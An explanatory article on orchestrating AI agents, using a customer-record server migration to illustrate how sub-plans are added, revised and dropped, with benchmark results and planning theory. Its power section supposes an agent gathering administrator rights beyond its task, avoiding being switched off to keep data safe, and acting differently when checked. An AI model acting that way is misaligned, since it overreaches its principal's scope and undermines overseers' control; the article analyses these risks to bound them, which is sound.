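# Agents that manage plans: how they extend and abandon sub-plans, the risk of open-ended power, and ways to bound them

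## What an orchestrating agent is and what can go wrong

An orchestrating agent is an AI system that carries out a large task by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to other agents or to ordinary programs, and changing the division as results come in. Current ones mostly run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, describes such an agent as a language model inside software that keeps it in a loop of planning the next step, acting through the available tools and observing the outcome. In the framework, an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had written it. The word does not imply understanding or intent, and "decides" and "chooses" need the same caution.

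Orchestration is still more common in some settings than others. Research systems have used it for some years, including the one Fourney, Bansal and colleagues described in *Magentic-One* (2024). Reid and colleagues, who talked with firms in mid-2026, report that commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Outside programming, they found that organisations had plenty of agents but seldom connected them on purpose.

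### Moving the customer records

Suppose a company keeps 200,000 customer records on an ageing server. On Monday its IT manager tells an orchestrator to move them to a new server by Friday. The orchestrator is the agent that holds the overall plan, assigns the parts and decides whether to extend, revise or drop them. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Here the principal is the company, and the IT manager speaks for it. The orchestrator's plan on Monday has four steps. Each arrow means the step on the left must finish before the step on the right starts.

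```
copy records → test the copy → switch over → delete the old copy
```

A drawing like this is a dependency graph. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) write it as D = (S, E), where S is the set of subtasks and E is the set of arrows between them. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its own start, because a subtask in such a loop would have to finish before it could begin.

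The plan is the set of actions together with this ordering. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026), a paper on automated planning, adds a third component, a tree that records which larger task each action came from. The tree is useful when the plan has to change, because it shows which actions belong together as a sub-plan, a part of the plan that serves one intermediate goal. An orchestrator that gives up that goal can then tell which actions should be dropped too.

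The orchestrator does none of the copying. It starts a sub-agent for each sub-plan, which is an agent or process with that one job. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes machine-checkable mathematics. In that system, a sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files it receives. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the hand-over to a subgoal, a working context, a set of tools and a budget. The sub-agent that tests the copy might get the subgoal "check that every record opens", a description of the record format, read access to both servers, and a budget of 500 steps. It has to find any other information it needs or work without it.

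The orchestrator changes Monday's plan three times during the week. On Tuesday the test turns up 4,000 records with garbled accented names, because the two servers store text differently. The orchestrator adds a sub-plan to convert those names and test them again. The second test is a new step, because an arrow back to Tuesday's test would make a loop. On Wednesday the sub-agent preparing the switch-over reports that the records will be offline for forty minutes, so the orchestrator revises the switch-over sub-plan, moving it from Thursday noon to Thursday night. On Thursday afternoon the orchestrator learns that the invoicing program still reads the old server at the end of every month, so it drops the deletion and tells the IT manager why.

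```
copy → test → convert 4,000 names → test them again → switch over at night
              └────────────── added ──────────────┘   └──── revised ─────┘

delete the old copy: dropped
```

Feng and colleagues give their orchestrator much the same options. It can start a new sub-agent, revise what a running one is working with, stop one, or finish and return an answer.

### What the agent can do, may do and was meant to do

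*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks, transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, and set clear roles and boundaries. The server move could go wrong on any of these even if every record arrives safely.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) separates an agent's capabilities, which determine whether an action is feasible, from its authority, which covers what the agent may do and what it may require of others. An agent can have either without the other. If a forgotten password happens to open the payroll server, the orchestrator can read salaries without having the authority to. It might also have the manager's permission to restart the new server but be unable to do so because the network is down.

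A task's scope is the actions, resources and time that the principal meant it to involve. Suppose the manager asked the orchestrator to move customer records, gave it the administrator password for all forty machines in the company, and told it to use whatever it needed. Borrowing disk space from the payroll server would then be within its authority but outside the task's scope, since nobody who asks for customer records to be moved is thinking of the payroll server. An agent that knowingly goes outside the scope overreaches. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, measures overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes the use of resources that an agent was not meant to have among its examples.

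A side effect is a change in the world that was not part of the task and was not counted in the objective. If the orchestrator had deleted the old copy on Friday as planned, the month's invoices would have failed. That would have been a side effect but not overreach, because the orchestrator would not have known about the invoices. A rule against knowingly leaving the scope does not prevent harm that the agent fails to foresee.

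Writing the terms down helps with some of this. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the record of what an agent may do for its principal a mandate, which covers goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it. For the server move, the mandate might require all records to be readable on the new server, limit the agent to two specified machines, expire on Friday at six, allow up to an hour offline at night, and forbid purchases. The paper also points out that the agent has to translate the mandate into its own internal goals and rules, which may differ from what the principal meant, and that the principal cannot observe the agent's internal state directly.

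### How an agent comes to have too much power

Power, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Moving the records takes little power, because the orchestrator only has to read from one server, write to another, and change the address where other programs look for the records. Suppose that on Friday evening it nevertheless has administrator rights over all forty machines. It could have gotten these rights in three ways.

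The most ordinary explanation for an agent's broad permissions is that somebody granted them. The manager had a password that opened everything and shared it because making a new account with rights to two servers would have taken an hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that even an agent whose identity is certain can misuse valid authority when that authority is too broad. The paper contrasts scoped delegation, which limits resources, operations, time and purpose, with unscoped delegation, which gives the agent authority it can reuse in other tasks. The administrator password is unscoped in this sense because it still works after the move is over.

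Agents can also pass excess authority to their sub-agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a sub-agent that is assigned to analyse a document but tries to write to the user's mailbox, which document analysis never requires. Whether an attacker controls the sub-agent or it is merely misconfigured, it can do harm if it has that access. The paper proposes giving a sub-agent only the powers its subtask needs. Reid and colleagues likewise hold that a new agent's authority should generally be a subset of its parent's, though a subset can still be far too large, such as access to thirty-nine of the parent's forty machines.

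Another possible explanation is the agent's objective. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the usual distinction between instrumental goals, which are means to an end, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. A developer can make power a terminal goal, on purpose or by accident. For example, the firm behind the orchestrator might want a versatile product and train it with a small bonus for every system it can operate. The firm might instead reward a formal measure of influence such as empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings. If the orchestrator learned to value such power for its own sake, it would collect administrator rights even while the copy was going well. A better-worded instruction from the IT manager would not remove this incentive, because it came from training.

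The remaining explanation applies even if the manager is careful and the bonus is well chosen. Suppose the manager had said, "Make sure our data is always safe." A backup at a second site would make the data safer, but so would control over every machine that might corrupt it, the right to stop employees from deleting files, and a budget for spare hardware. An orchestrator can't protect the data once someone switches it off, so preventing that would also serve the goal. The goal doesn't mention power, but power is useful for achieving it, and there is no point at which the goal is fully met.

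Philosophers and AI researchers call the general version of this argument instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. The thesis is contested, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* raises the possibility that it holds only weakly or does not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. The server example shows that an innocent instruction can make power useful, but it does not settle this dispute or show how often a real agent would seek power as a result.

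An observer who saw only the forty machines could not tell these explanations apart. Taking back the password would help distinguish them. An orchestrator that was simply given too much access should carry on with the two servers it needs. One with a bonus for access has a reason to look for another way in, whatever its current task. One with the "always safe" instruction has the same reason, but only until the manager replaces that instruction with a bounded task. This test is idealised, since an agent might behave differently when it detects that someone is checking, but it shows why the first case calls for narrower permissions, the second for a different objective, and the third for a different instruction.

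### Clear and open-ended outcomes

The alternative instruction for the server move is "all records readable on the new server, nothing else changed". It is intuitively safer than "make sure our data is always safe", but explaining why takes some care.

One difference is that an agent can finish the server move. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, give every goal their agent adopts a success condition, an unachievable condition and a deadline. When either condition comes true, the agent drops the goal, even if the plan still has steps left. Both conditions are easy to write for the server move. The goal has succeeded when all 200,000 records open on the new machine and the company's other systems are unchanged. It is unachievable if, for example, the old disk dies and no backup exists. With "always safe", the success condition never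 comes true because the goal has no end date. The unachievable condition comes true only after a disaster, so the agent ordinarily has no point at which it can drop the goal.

Goals without an end are common, though, and most of them are harmless. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls them maintenance goals, as opposed to achievement goals, and gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room within an acceptable temperature range for years. Sifakis similarly distinguishes invariant goals, which must hold at all times, from transient goals, which an agent sets aside once it reaches them. He argues that an agent needs both, since an invariant such as "never collide" prevents bad outcomes but doesn't get the car to its destination. Even the clear instruction contains an invariant, because "nothing else changed" has to hold throughout the move.

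So the problem can't just be that a goal has no end point. "Nothing else changed" restricts only the orchestrator's own actions, so an orchestrator that did nothing would comply perfectly. "Always safe" makes the orchestrator responsible for the state of the world, where disks fail and thieves exist whether or not it acts. It can't comply by doing nothing, and doing more nearly always helps a little. A thermostat is also responsible for a state of the world, but it has only one switch and a range of temperatures that counts as good enough.

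*Task goal*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't qualify, because more effort always yields more paperclips. Neither does "always safe", because it isn't limited in time or effort.

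A goal with a deadline and a yes-or-no result can still be open-ended, as the entry shows with Disney's sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron before one o'clock. At one o'clock the cauldron is either full or not, and no outcome is better than full. But if the broomstick chooses whatever actions make "full" most probable, it can never be completely certain it has succeeded, since its camera may be faulty or its memory wrong. Another bucket always raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

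The same arithmetic applies to the records. Let p be the orchestrator's probability that every record is readable. One complete test might bring p to 0.99, a second to 0.999, and a third, with an independent program on a fresh machine, to 0.9999. Since p never reaches 1, an orchestrator that maximises p always has a reason to run another test, and eventually to seek more machines for testing. An orchestrator that accepts any course of action with p of at least 0.95 can stop after the first test. The two orchestrators have the same instruction but pursue it differently, so a clear outcome helps only if the agent also has a standard for "good enough".

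Even then, *Task goal* acknowledges a gap. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, so the threshold removes the reason for excess but doesn't forbid it. Only the condition "nothing else changed" does, and no agent can obey it literally, since making any copy uses electricity and writes log files. The condition would also forbid deleting the old copy, which is the last step of Monday's plan, so somebody has to decide which changes count.

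A company also can't rely on clear outcomes alone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that people and organisations often pursue loosely defined goals. A small business aims to stay solvent, and a research department aims to make "progress" without knowing in advance what it will find. Similarly, the company wants its data to be safe next year. *Task AGI*, another Alignment Forum entry, describes a system that could suit this case. It follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope, and can ask the user questions before and during the work. The IT manager could order a backup every night and a trial restoration every month, while people remain responsible for the open-ended purpose of keeping the data safe. However, a threat that no order covers may go unhandled until a person notices it.

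The server move leaves several questions open. How does an orchestrator make choices such as converting the names or giving up the deletion, and will a sub-agent already working on a dropped task stop? Why would wide power cause harm when nobody built the agent to be harmful, and how much of that argument rests on evidence? Which would work better, limits on what the objective rewards or limits on what the agent may do, when the agent is capable enough to find ways around either?

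## How orchestrators add, revise and drop sub-plans

During the server move, the orchestrator added the name conversion, revised the switch-over and dropped the deletion, each time because it had learned something that didn't fit the plan. Orchestrating systems make such changes inside a loop. Designs differ mainly in when the orchestrator can reconsider the plan and what it can then change.

### Two loops and a stall counter

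In Magentic-One, which Fourney and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2024, an orchestrator directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator makes the plan in an outer loop and carries it out through these agents in an inner loop.

Before planning, the orchestrator fills in a task ledger, which lists the facts in the request, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and educated guesses. Because the ledger lists guesses separately, agents can use one when they get stuck without mistaking it for a confirmed fact. The orchestrator then writes a plan in ordinary sentences and assigns each step to an agent. The plan is a hint that agents don't have to follow exactly.

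In each round of the inner loop, the orchestrator answers five questions:

- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

A round with repetition or no progress adds one to a stall counter. Suppose the agent that copies the customer records keeps trying a password that the old server rejects:

```
round   action                     repeating?   progress?   stall count
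1       log in with password A     no           no          1
2       log in with password A     yes          no          2
3       log in with password A     yes          no          3 → new plan
```

Fourney and colleagues set the threshold at 2 in their experiments, so the orchestrator returns to the outer loop when the count reaches 3. It writes down what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to try differently, then updates the ledger and rewrites the plan. Every agent also clears its context, the text its language model reads when producing output. This removes instructions left over from the old plan, but also anything useful that wasn't recorded in the ledger. If an agent had noticed that the old server closes connections after ten minutes and nobody recorded it, the team would have to rediscover it.

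The plan is plain text, so the orchestrator adds a sub-plan by writing it into the next version and drops one by leaving it out. The loops end when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. If it reaches a limit, it may report its best guess. That suits a test with no penalty for wrong guesses, but the IT manager would rather be told that the move had not finished.

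Fourney and colleagues tested how much the orchestrator's bookkeeping contributes by replacing the orchestrator with a simple version that only picks which agent acts next. Performance fell by 31% on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions take several steps of browsing, file reading or calculation and have one short correct answer. This must be a relative fall, since the full system answered only about 32% of GAIA's separate test questions with the same language model. The simple version also lacked both loops' ledgers, the plan, the progress checks, the loop detection and the explicit instructions to agents, so we can't tell from this result how much revising plans contributes. For comparison, removing only the file-reading agent lowered performance by 39%.

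The most common fault in Magentic-One's logs was repeating actions that had not worked, such as running the same failed web search again without changing the query. The second most common was declaring a task complete without checking the result. GPT-4o wrote the post-mortems and assigned these labels, so the ranking depends on how accurately it interpreted the logs. The result is still surprising, because the stall counter exists to catch repetition. One possible reason is that the model that chooses the next action also judges whether the team is making progress, and it may count a slightly reworded search as progress.

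### Revising by starting a new sub-agent

Magentic-One's team is fixed, so an orchestrator that needs some other skill has to do without it. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, had the orchestrator design a new sub-agent for every sub-plan instead. They describe a sub-agent by four components:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, C is the context, T is the set of tools, and M is the language model that carries out the instruction. For the garbled names, I might be "convert these 4,000 names and report any that fail", C a description of how the two servers store text, and T a program for running code. M might be a cheap model, since the job is simple.

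The orchestrator has only two actions, delegating and finishing. It can't open a file, run a command, or change a sub-agent that is already running. To revise a sub-plan, it waits for the sub-agent to return and then delegates again with a better instruction. To drop a sub-plan, it stops delegating it.

In one of the GAIA runs, for example, the orchestrator had to find how many figures in a museum's set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. Its first instruction gave the wrong catalogue numbers, and the sub-agent found unrelated artworks. The second instruction ruled those numbers out and suggested others. On the fifth attempt the sub-agent ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator added this to the context for the sixth. By the seventh attempt the orchestrator's tentative answer was eleven. It used the remaining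 attempts to check whether any other animal had paws instead of hands, and gave the correct answer on the tenth.

Each new sub-agent starts with no context, so what the orchestrator passes on matters a good deal. Ruan and colleagues compared three policies on 50 GAIA questions. Sub-agents that received only an instruction answered 43 correctly, those that received the orchestrator's entire history answered 42, and those that received a selection from it answered 48. The sample is small, but it suggests that passing on the entire history is no better than passing on only an instruction.

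Starting over can also destroy work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, each sub-agent got a fresh copy of the computer, so a second sub-agent started without anything the first had installed. The orchestrator therefore had instructions to list which earlier steps to repeat and which to avoid. On the company's real servers, however, everything the first sub-agent did, including its mistakes, would still be there when the second one started.

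Ruan and colleagues report that AOrchestra, with Gemini 3 Flash as the language model throughout, scored 80.0% on GAIA, against 66.1% for the best rival system. The figures were 52.9% and 34.3% on Terminal-Bench, and 82% and 64% on SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real faults in software projects. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the sub-agents' model, AOrchestra scored 76% on SWE-Bench Verified, while Mini-SWE, a simple single agent for programming, scored 84%.

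These margins were smaller when a different group, Feng and colleagues, later retested AOrchestra with the same language model on the same two benchmarks. In the table below, ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

| System | GAIA, original test | GAIA, re-test | SWE-Bench, original test | SWE-Bench, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1% | 69.1% | 64% | 53% |
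| Mini-SWE | 58.2% | 75.2% | 56% | 75% |
| AOrchestra | 80.0% | 76.4% | 82% | 76% |

In the original test, AOrchestra beat the better of these two single agents by 22 points on GAIA and 18 on SWE-Bench. In the re-test, its lead was about one point on each. AOrchestra's own scores fell somewhat, but the lead shrank mostly because Mini-SWE did far better. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival orchestrator and had nothing to gain from a strong single agent, so their higher figures for it deserve some weight. The setups probably differed in prompts and tools. A large reported gain from orchestration may partly reflect a poorly configured single agent.

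### Growing the plan as results arrive

AOrchestra keeps no explicit record of which sub-plans depend on which. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restores that record with a planner that keeps a dependency graph alongside the tree of tasks and subtasks. The planner leaves parts of the tree blank until it has enough information to fill them in.

A sub-plan at the bottom of the tree is ready when nobody has started it and everything it depends on has finished. The planner then either hands it over for execution or splits it into smaller sub-plans. Before splitting it, the planner checks that the smaller sub-plans cover all of the original and that no chain of dependencies forms a loop. In the server move, Monday's plan could have contained a step called "fix whatever the test finds". On Tuesday, with the test results in, the planner would split this step into converting the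 names and testing them again. This would add two sub-plans without revising anything, because Monday's plan had left the details of that step to be filled in later.

Here, a sub-plan can count as finished without having succeeded. The sub-plans that depend on it then go ahead with whatever it found, even if its question is still open. This keeps one failure from freezing the whole plan, but it would be reckless for some tasks. For example, a finished test of the copy isn't enough reason to switch to the new server, because the test may have failed.

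A separate local orchestrator runs each sub-plan. It can dispatch up to three sub-agents at a time, wait for their reports, or finish. When it finishes, it stops any sub-agents whose work it no longer needs, so it drops work explicitly rather than just leaving it out of the next plan. It is instructed to finish once a second agent has independently confirmed a complete answer, or once there are no distinct ways left to find one. The confirmation step is meant to prevent the orchestrator from declaring success without checking, a common fault in Magentic-One.

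If the whole plan fails, the planner can discard the tree and build a new one, though only once per task in the experiments. It keeps facts that have a source and a supporting quotation and uses them to make the new plan, but every new sub-plan starts as unfinished. In one test question, the system had to find a blog post listing 24 songs and name the third. The first plan never found the post. The second kept the list of posts already ruled out, added a search based on a weekly feature mentioned in the question, and found the post. With rebuilding turned off, the system wrongly answered "Silent Night".

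Deng and colleagues tested the design on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. It answered 89.7% correctly. Using the same language model, ReAct answered 73.9% correctly, and Agent Team, an orchestrator without an explicit dependency graph, answered 87.3%. Agent Team comes from Apodex, the company that supported the research. The gap between the design and Agent Team was much wider on a set of physics research problems, where the design scored 46.0 out of 100 and Agent Team scored 35.8, but a single-agent system also beat Agent Team on those problems, with 39.9.

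The effect of revising the plan is less clear. On 200 of the BrowseComp questions, the full system got 184 right, a version that planned everything in advance got 181, and a version that could not rebuild its plan got 179. Each version ran only once. The full system correctly answered nine questions that the version without rebuilding got wrong, and the reverse happened on four. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Rebuilding may well help, but this test can't establish that it does.

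The effect on effort was clearer, at least in this one set of runs. Planning in advance raised the median time from 25 to 30 minutes and led to more sub-agents and more rebuilding. In one question, the full system first found the names of a book's four authors and then checked which of them had written a children's book. The version that planned in advance also reached the right answer, but it had to search for children's authors in general and then match the two lists.

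### Changing a task while it runs

In AOrchestra the orchestrator has to wait for a sub-agent to return before it can revise anything. Feng and colleagues worked out what the wait costs. Suppose a sub-agent runs for H steps, and its task stops making sense at one of them, each equally likely. If the orchestrator can act only at the end, the probability that it acts within δ steps of the problem is

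P = δ / H, or 1 if δ is larger than H.

The orchestrator can step in soon enough only if the problem arises in the last δ steps of the assignment. If the sub-agent testing the copied records has 500 steps, and a mistaken test becomes harmful after 25 (δ = 25), the orchestrator has a 5% chance of stepping in soon enough. Shorter assignments improve the odds, but a sub-agent needs enough steps to do something coherent.

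Feng and colleagues' system, POrchestra, avoids the wait by letting a sub-agent pause and ask for a change at any step. The sub-agent sends its status, a request and evidence for the request. The orchestrator can then change any part of the original hand-over, from the task to the budget, and the sub-agent continues with its memory of the work intact. When the researchers disabled one kind of change at a time, disabling changes to the task lowered success the most, by 10.2 percentage points. Removing the evidence from the messages hurt performance more than removing the status or the request, presumably because the orchestrator then has to trust the sub-agent's account.

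The main test was GAIA2, which simulates a person's email, calendar and other applications and lets new messages arrive while the agent is working. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash running the sub-agents, POrchestra completed 55.5% of 128 scenarios, compared with 44.5% for ReAct and 43.0% for AOrchestra. On the older benchmarks, where little changes during the task, POrchestra beat the next best system by only four of 165 questions on GAIA and one of 100 software faults on SWE-Bench.

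POrchestra completed 46.9% of the 32 GAIA2 scenarios in which the requirements change midway, compared with 37.5% for ReAct and 24.1% for AOrchestra. ReAct, which has no orchestrator, also beat AOrchestra on these scenarios with one of the two other language models in the study. A single agent reads the new message itself and can respond at once. When the work is split, the agent that receives the message is not the one that decides what to do about it, so POrchestra partly undoes a delay that orchestration created.

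A sub-agent may be slow to ask for help even when it can. One sub-agent had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland that Wikipedia gave on 1 January 2021. It made 26 searches and page visits, most of them variations on the same search, before it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and instructions for retrieving page histories, and its next action found the figure.

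### What prompts a revision

Whatever the design, something has to prompt the orchestrator to reconsider. The usual signals each have a blind spot, which the server move illustrates.

| Signal | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: a tool returns an error | The old server rejects a password | The 4,000 garbled names, which the copying program writes without an error |
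| Stall: several rounds without progress | The same password, tried three times | Steady progress on a sub-plan that no longer makes sense, such as preparing to delete the old copy |
| New information | The invoicing program still reads the old server | Anything that no agent looks for, or that a sub-agent sees but does not report |
| Budget spent | A test that runs past its 500 steps | Every problem that arises before the steps run out |

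An orchestrator also can't tell from a spent budget alone whether the sub-agent was lost or nearly done. The sub-agent in the zodiac question ran out of time after finding the most important clue in the search. An orchestrator that treated the timeout only as a failure would have discarded that clue.

Feng and colleagues compared several signals by taking a tool away from sub-agents at random moments. When sub-agents could ask for help, the system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. When the orchestrator instead checked in every 5, 10 or 20 steps, more frequent checks worked better but used more resources. A missing tool is easy to notice, though, because the sub-agent finds out as soon as it tries to use it. The 92% recovery rate is therefore probably weak evidence of how well the system would handle problems like the garbled names, where everything appears to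 work.

On complete GAIA2 tasks, frequent check-ins helped when requirements changed but could interrupt the work and lower overall success. A system that reconsidered its plan only when a sub-agent finished or hit an error could miss changed requirements, because they often produce no error. The next section covers the theory of how much an agent should reconsider.

### How well agents change course

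When a plan fails, an agent has to notice the failure and then find another plan. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) isolates the second ability with a benchmark of 830 questions about the contents of databases and 4,450 small programs, or functions, for answering them. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. Typically one function gives the answer directly, and a combination of others gives the same answer in steps. When the agent finds a suitable function and tries to use it, the benchmark makes that function unavailable. The question is still solvable, so an ideal agent would score as well as it would with the function available.

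In the server move, this would be like losing the command that exports all customer records at once. The orchestrator could still ask for a list of customers and fetch each record separately.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of the openly available Llama and Qwen models. All of them had significant difficulty recovering when a function failed, and none came close to the ideal. They could often pick the right function at first but then failed to pursue an alternative, even when the researchers gave them a short list of functions so they didn't have to search. More irrelevant functions on the list made recovery harder. Larger models were more accurate in general, but size alone did little to prevent them from losing accuracy when functions failed.

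All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The Greenland search is only one case, but there a system published in 2026 also kept retrying small variations when the task needed a different kind of tool. Agents can also be inventive: when Fourney and colleagues removed the agents that write and run code, the file-reading agent read a program and worked out what it would print. The same inventiveness can lead an agent to act outside its task, as a later section describes.

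Agents can also fail by giving up too soon. In Ruan and colleagues' GAIA runs, 34 of the 165 tasks succeeded only after more than five attempts. When the researchers trained a small model on examples of good orchestration, its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, and it made 56% more attempts. These runs seem to differ from the repeated searches in Magentic-One because each attempt used what the previous one had found. The zodiac orchestrator went on for ten rounds without just repeating the same question.

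Starting many sub-agents or rebuilding the plan is nevertheless a sign that the answer may be wrong. In the 200-question test by Deng and colleagues, the system started an average of 21 sub-agents on questions it got right and 47.5 on those it got wrong. It rebuilt its plan on 35 questions and got 27 of them (77%) right, compared with 95% of the rest. Harder questions presumably cause both the rebuilding and the errors, so these figures don't show that rebuilding does harm, but an answer from a rebuilt plan deserves an extra check.

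Sometimes no alternative exists. Wang and colleagues included a condition in which every solution to a question was unavailable and returned a clear error message. Some models identified the task as impossible, while others kept trying until they ran out of turns. Most benchmarks give developers little reason to fix this. On GAIA or BrowseComp, reporting that a question remains open scores no better than a wrong guess, and a lucky guess scores full marks. HTN-Orchestrate reports which requirements are still unresolved when its budget runs out, although this does not raise its accuracy score. For the company with the 200,000 records, that report could be more useful than a few extra points of accuracy.

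## When to keep, repair, replace or abandon a plan

An orchestrator that has noticed a problem still has to decide how much of its plan to reconsider. It can keep going, repair the damaged part, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal and hand it back to its principal. Many orchestrating systems decide by convention, such as a fixed limit on stalls. Philosophers and planning researchers have studied for decades what the choice should depend on.

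### Why commit to a plan at all

Under classical decision theory, an agent should replan whenever anything changes, since the best plan may have changed too. Ordinary software carries on regardless of changes. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, Michael Georgeff rejects both extremes for agents that have limited time to think and whose world changes while they think. If the orchestrator reconsidered the whole server move after each of the 200,000 records, it would spend most of the week reconsidering.

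In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman asked why people form intentions at all, when they could choose the best action at each moment. Martha Pollack, another member of the panel, summarises his claim that rational agents concentrate on the intentions they already have and mostly skip options that conflict with them. For example, once the orchestrator intends to switch over on Thursday night, it can turn down a request to restart the new server that evening without weighing the request's merits. Something important enough can still override the intention. Pollack adds that an agent should commit to partial plans, because a complete one would rule out too many later options.

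An agent that commits to an intention also needs a rule for when to drop it. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff described three such rules in 1991. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes the intention has been achieved. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes it can't succeed. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while it still has the underlying goal.

If the old disk dies and no backup exists, a blindly committed orchestrator keeps trying to copy the records, while a single-minded one stops. But if the company decides on Wednesday to keep the old server after all, the single-minded orchestrator carries on with the unwanted move because it is still possible. An open-minded orchestrator would stop, but only if the company's decision changes the goal it is working from.

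Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points, which appeared, vanished and changed value while it planned and moved. Cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity, while bold agents finished the current plan first. Georgeff later wrote that when the grid changed slowly, an agent that never replanned collected points more efficiently than one that always did, because it wasted no time thinking, but it quickly fell behind as the changes sped up. He concluded that an agent should commit to its plans but reconsider them at crucial moments, which leaves open what makes a moment crucial.

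*When to Re-Plan* (2026) studies a loose parallel inside a neural network, a language model in which one component, the manager, sets subgoals for the rest of the network. The model predicted text slightly worse when the manager replaced the subgoal at every step than when there were no subgoals at all (a loss of 1.674 against 1.640, where lower is better). Holding each subgoal for three steps gave the best result, 1.544, and holding it for as many as eight raised the loss only a little. In this model, then, changing the subgoal too often did more harm than changing it too seldom. These are steps in a network's computation, so the three-step figure doesn't apply to a week-long project.

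### What repair saves

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reviews older work on whether repairing a plan is easier than making a new one. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing a plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. They also proved that changing the old plan as little as possible can be strictly harder, because the planner has to solve the same problem with an extra constraint.

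Worst cases may be rare, and repair has benefits besides saving computation. In 2006 Maria Fox and colleagues introduced plan stability, which they measured as the distance between an old plan and its replacement. They argued that stability is valuable because observers and cooperating agents rely on predictable plans. In one set of runs on DriverLog, a standard test problem about drivers and trucks, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. Repair's advantage grew with problem size.

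### A threshold for repair

Tewari assigns a value to stability and calculates which response has the highest value overall. The paper is a preprint, and its author works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI. It contains proofs and model computations but no new experiments with agents. A numerical checker found no violations in 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model, but this only confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

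The model starts with a plan that has n actions left. A disruption damages a share d of it. The three responses then have these payoffs:

```
repair:    V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × δ_R(d) × n
replan:    V − c_P − σ × δ_P × n
abandon:   W
```

V is the value of completing the best plan still available. A repaired plan is usually somewhat worse than a new one, and Δ(d) is the difference. Making the repair costs c_R(d), and making a new plan costs c_P. δ_R(d) × n and δ_P × n are the distances from the old plan to the repaired plan and to the new plan, measured as the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans being compared. The stability price σ is the loss that each of these differences causes to people and agents who relied on the old plan. W is what the agent gains by giving up the goal or handing it back.

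Tewari's baseline case has n = 30, V = 40, W = 20 and a replanning cost of 3. Replanning creates a distance of 0.8 × 30 = 24 actions. For repair, the cost is 6d^1.2, the loss of quality is 8d^1.5, and the distance is 0.25d × 30. These values give the following payoffs:

| Damage | Repair, price 0 | Replan, price 0 | Repair, price 0.25 | Replan, price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.4 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
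| 50% | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 80% | 29.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

When half the plan is damaged, replanning is better if nobody relied on the old plan, but repair is better if each change causes others a loss of a quarter of a unit. The ranking changes because replanning's 24 changes then cause a loss of 6 units, not because the repaired plan has improved.

The exact threshold is the damage at which repair and replanning pay the same. At a stability price of 0, it solves

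6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 = 3,

which gives d ≈ 0.322, since 1.54 + 1.46 = 3.00. The agent should repair if less than about 32% of the plan is damaged and replan otherwise. At a price of 0.25, replanning costs 6 units more and repair costs 1.875d more, so the equation becomes

6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 + 1.875d = 9.

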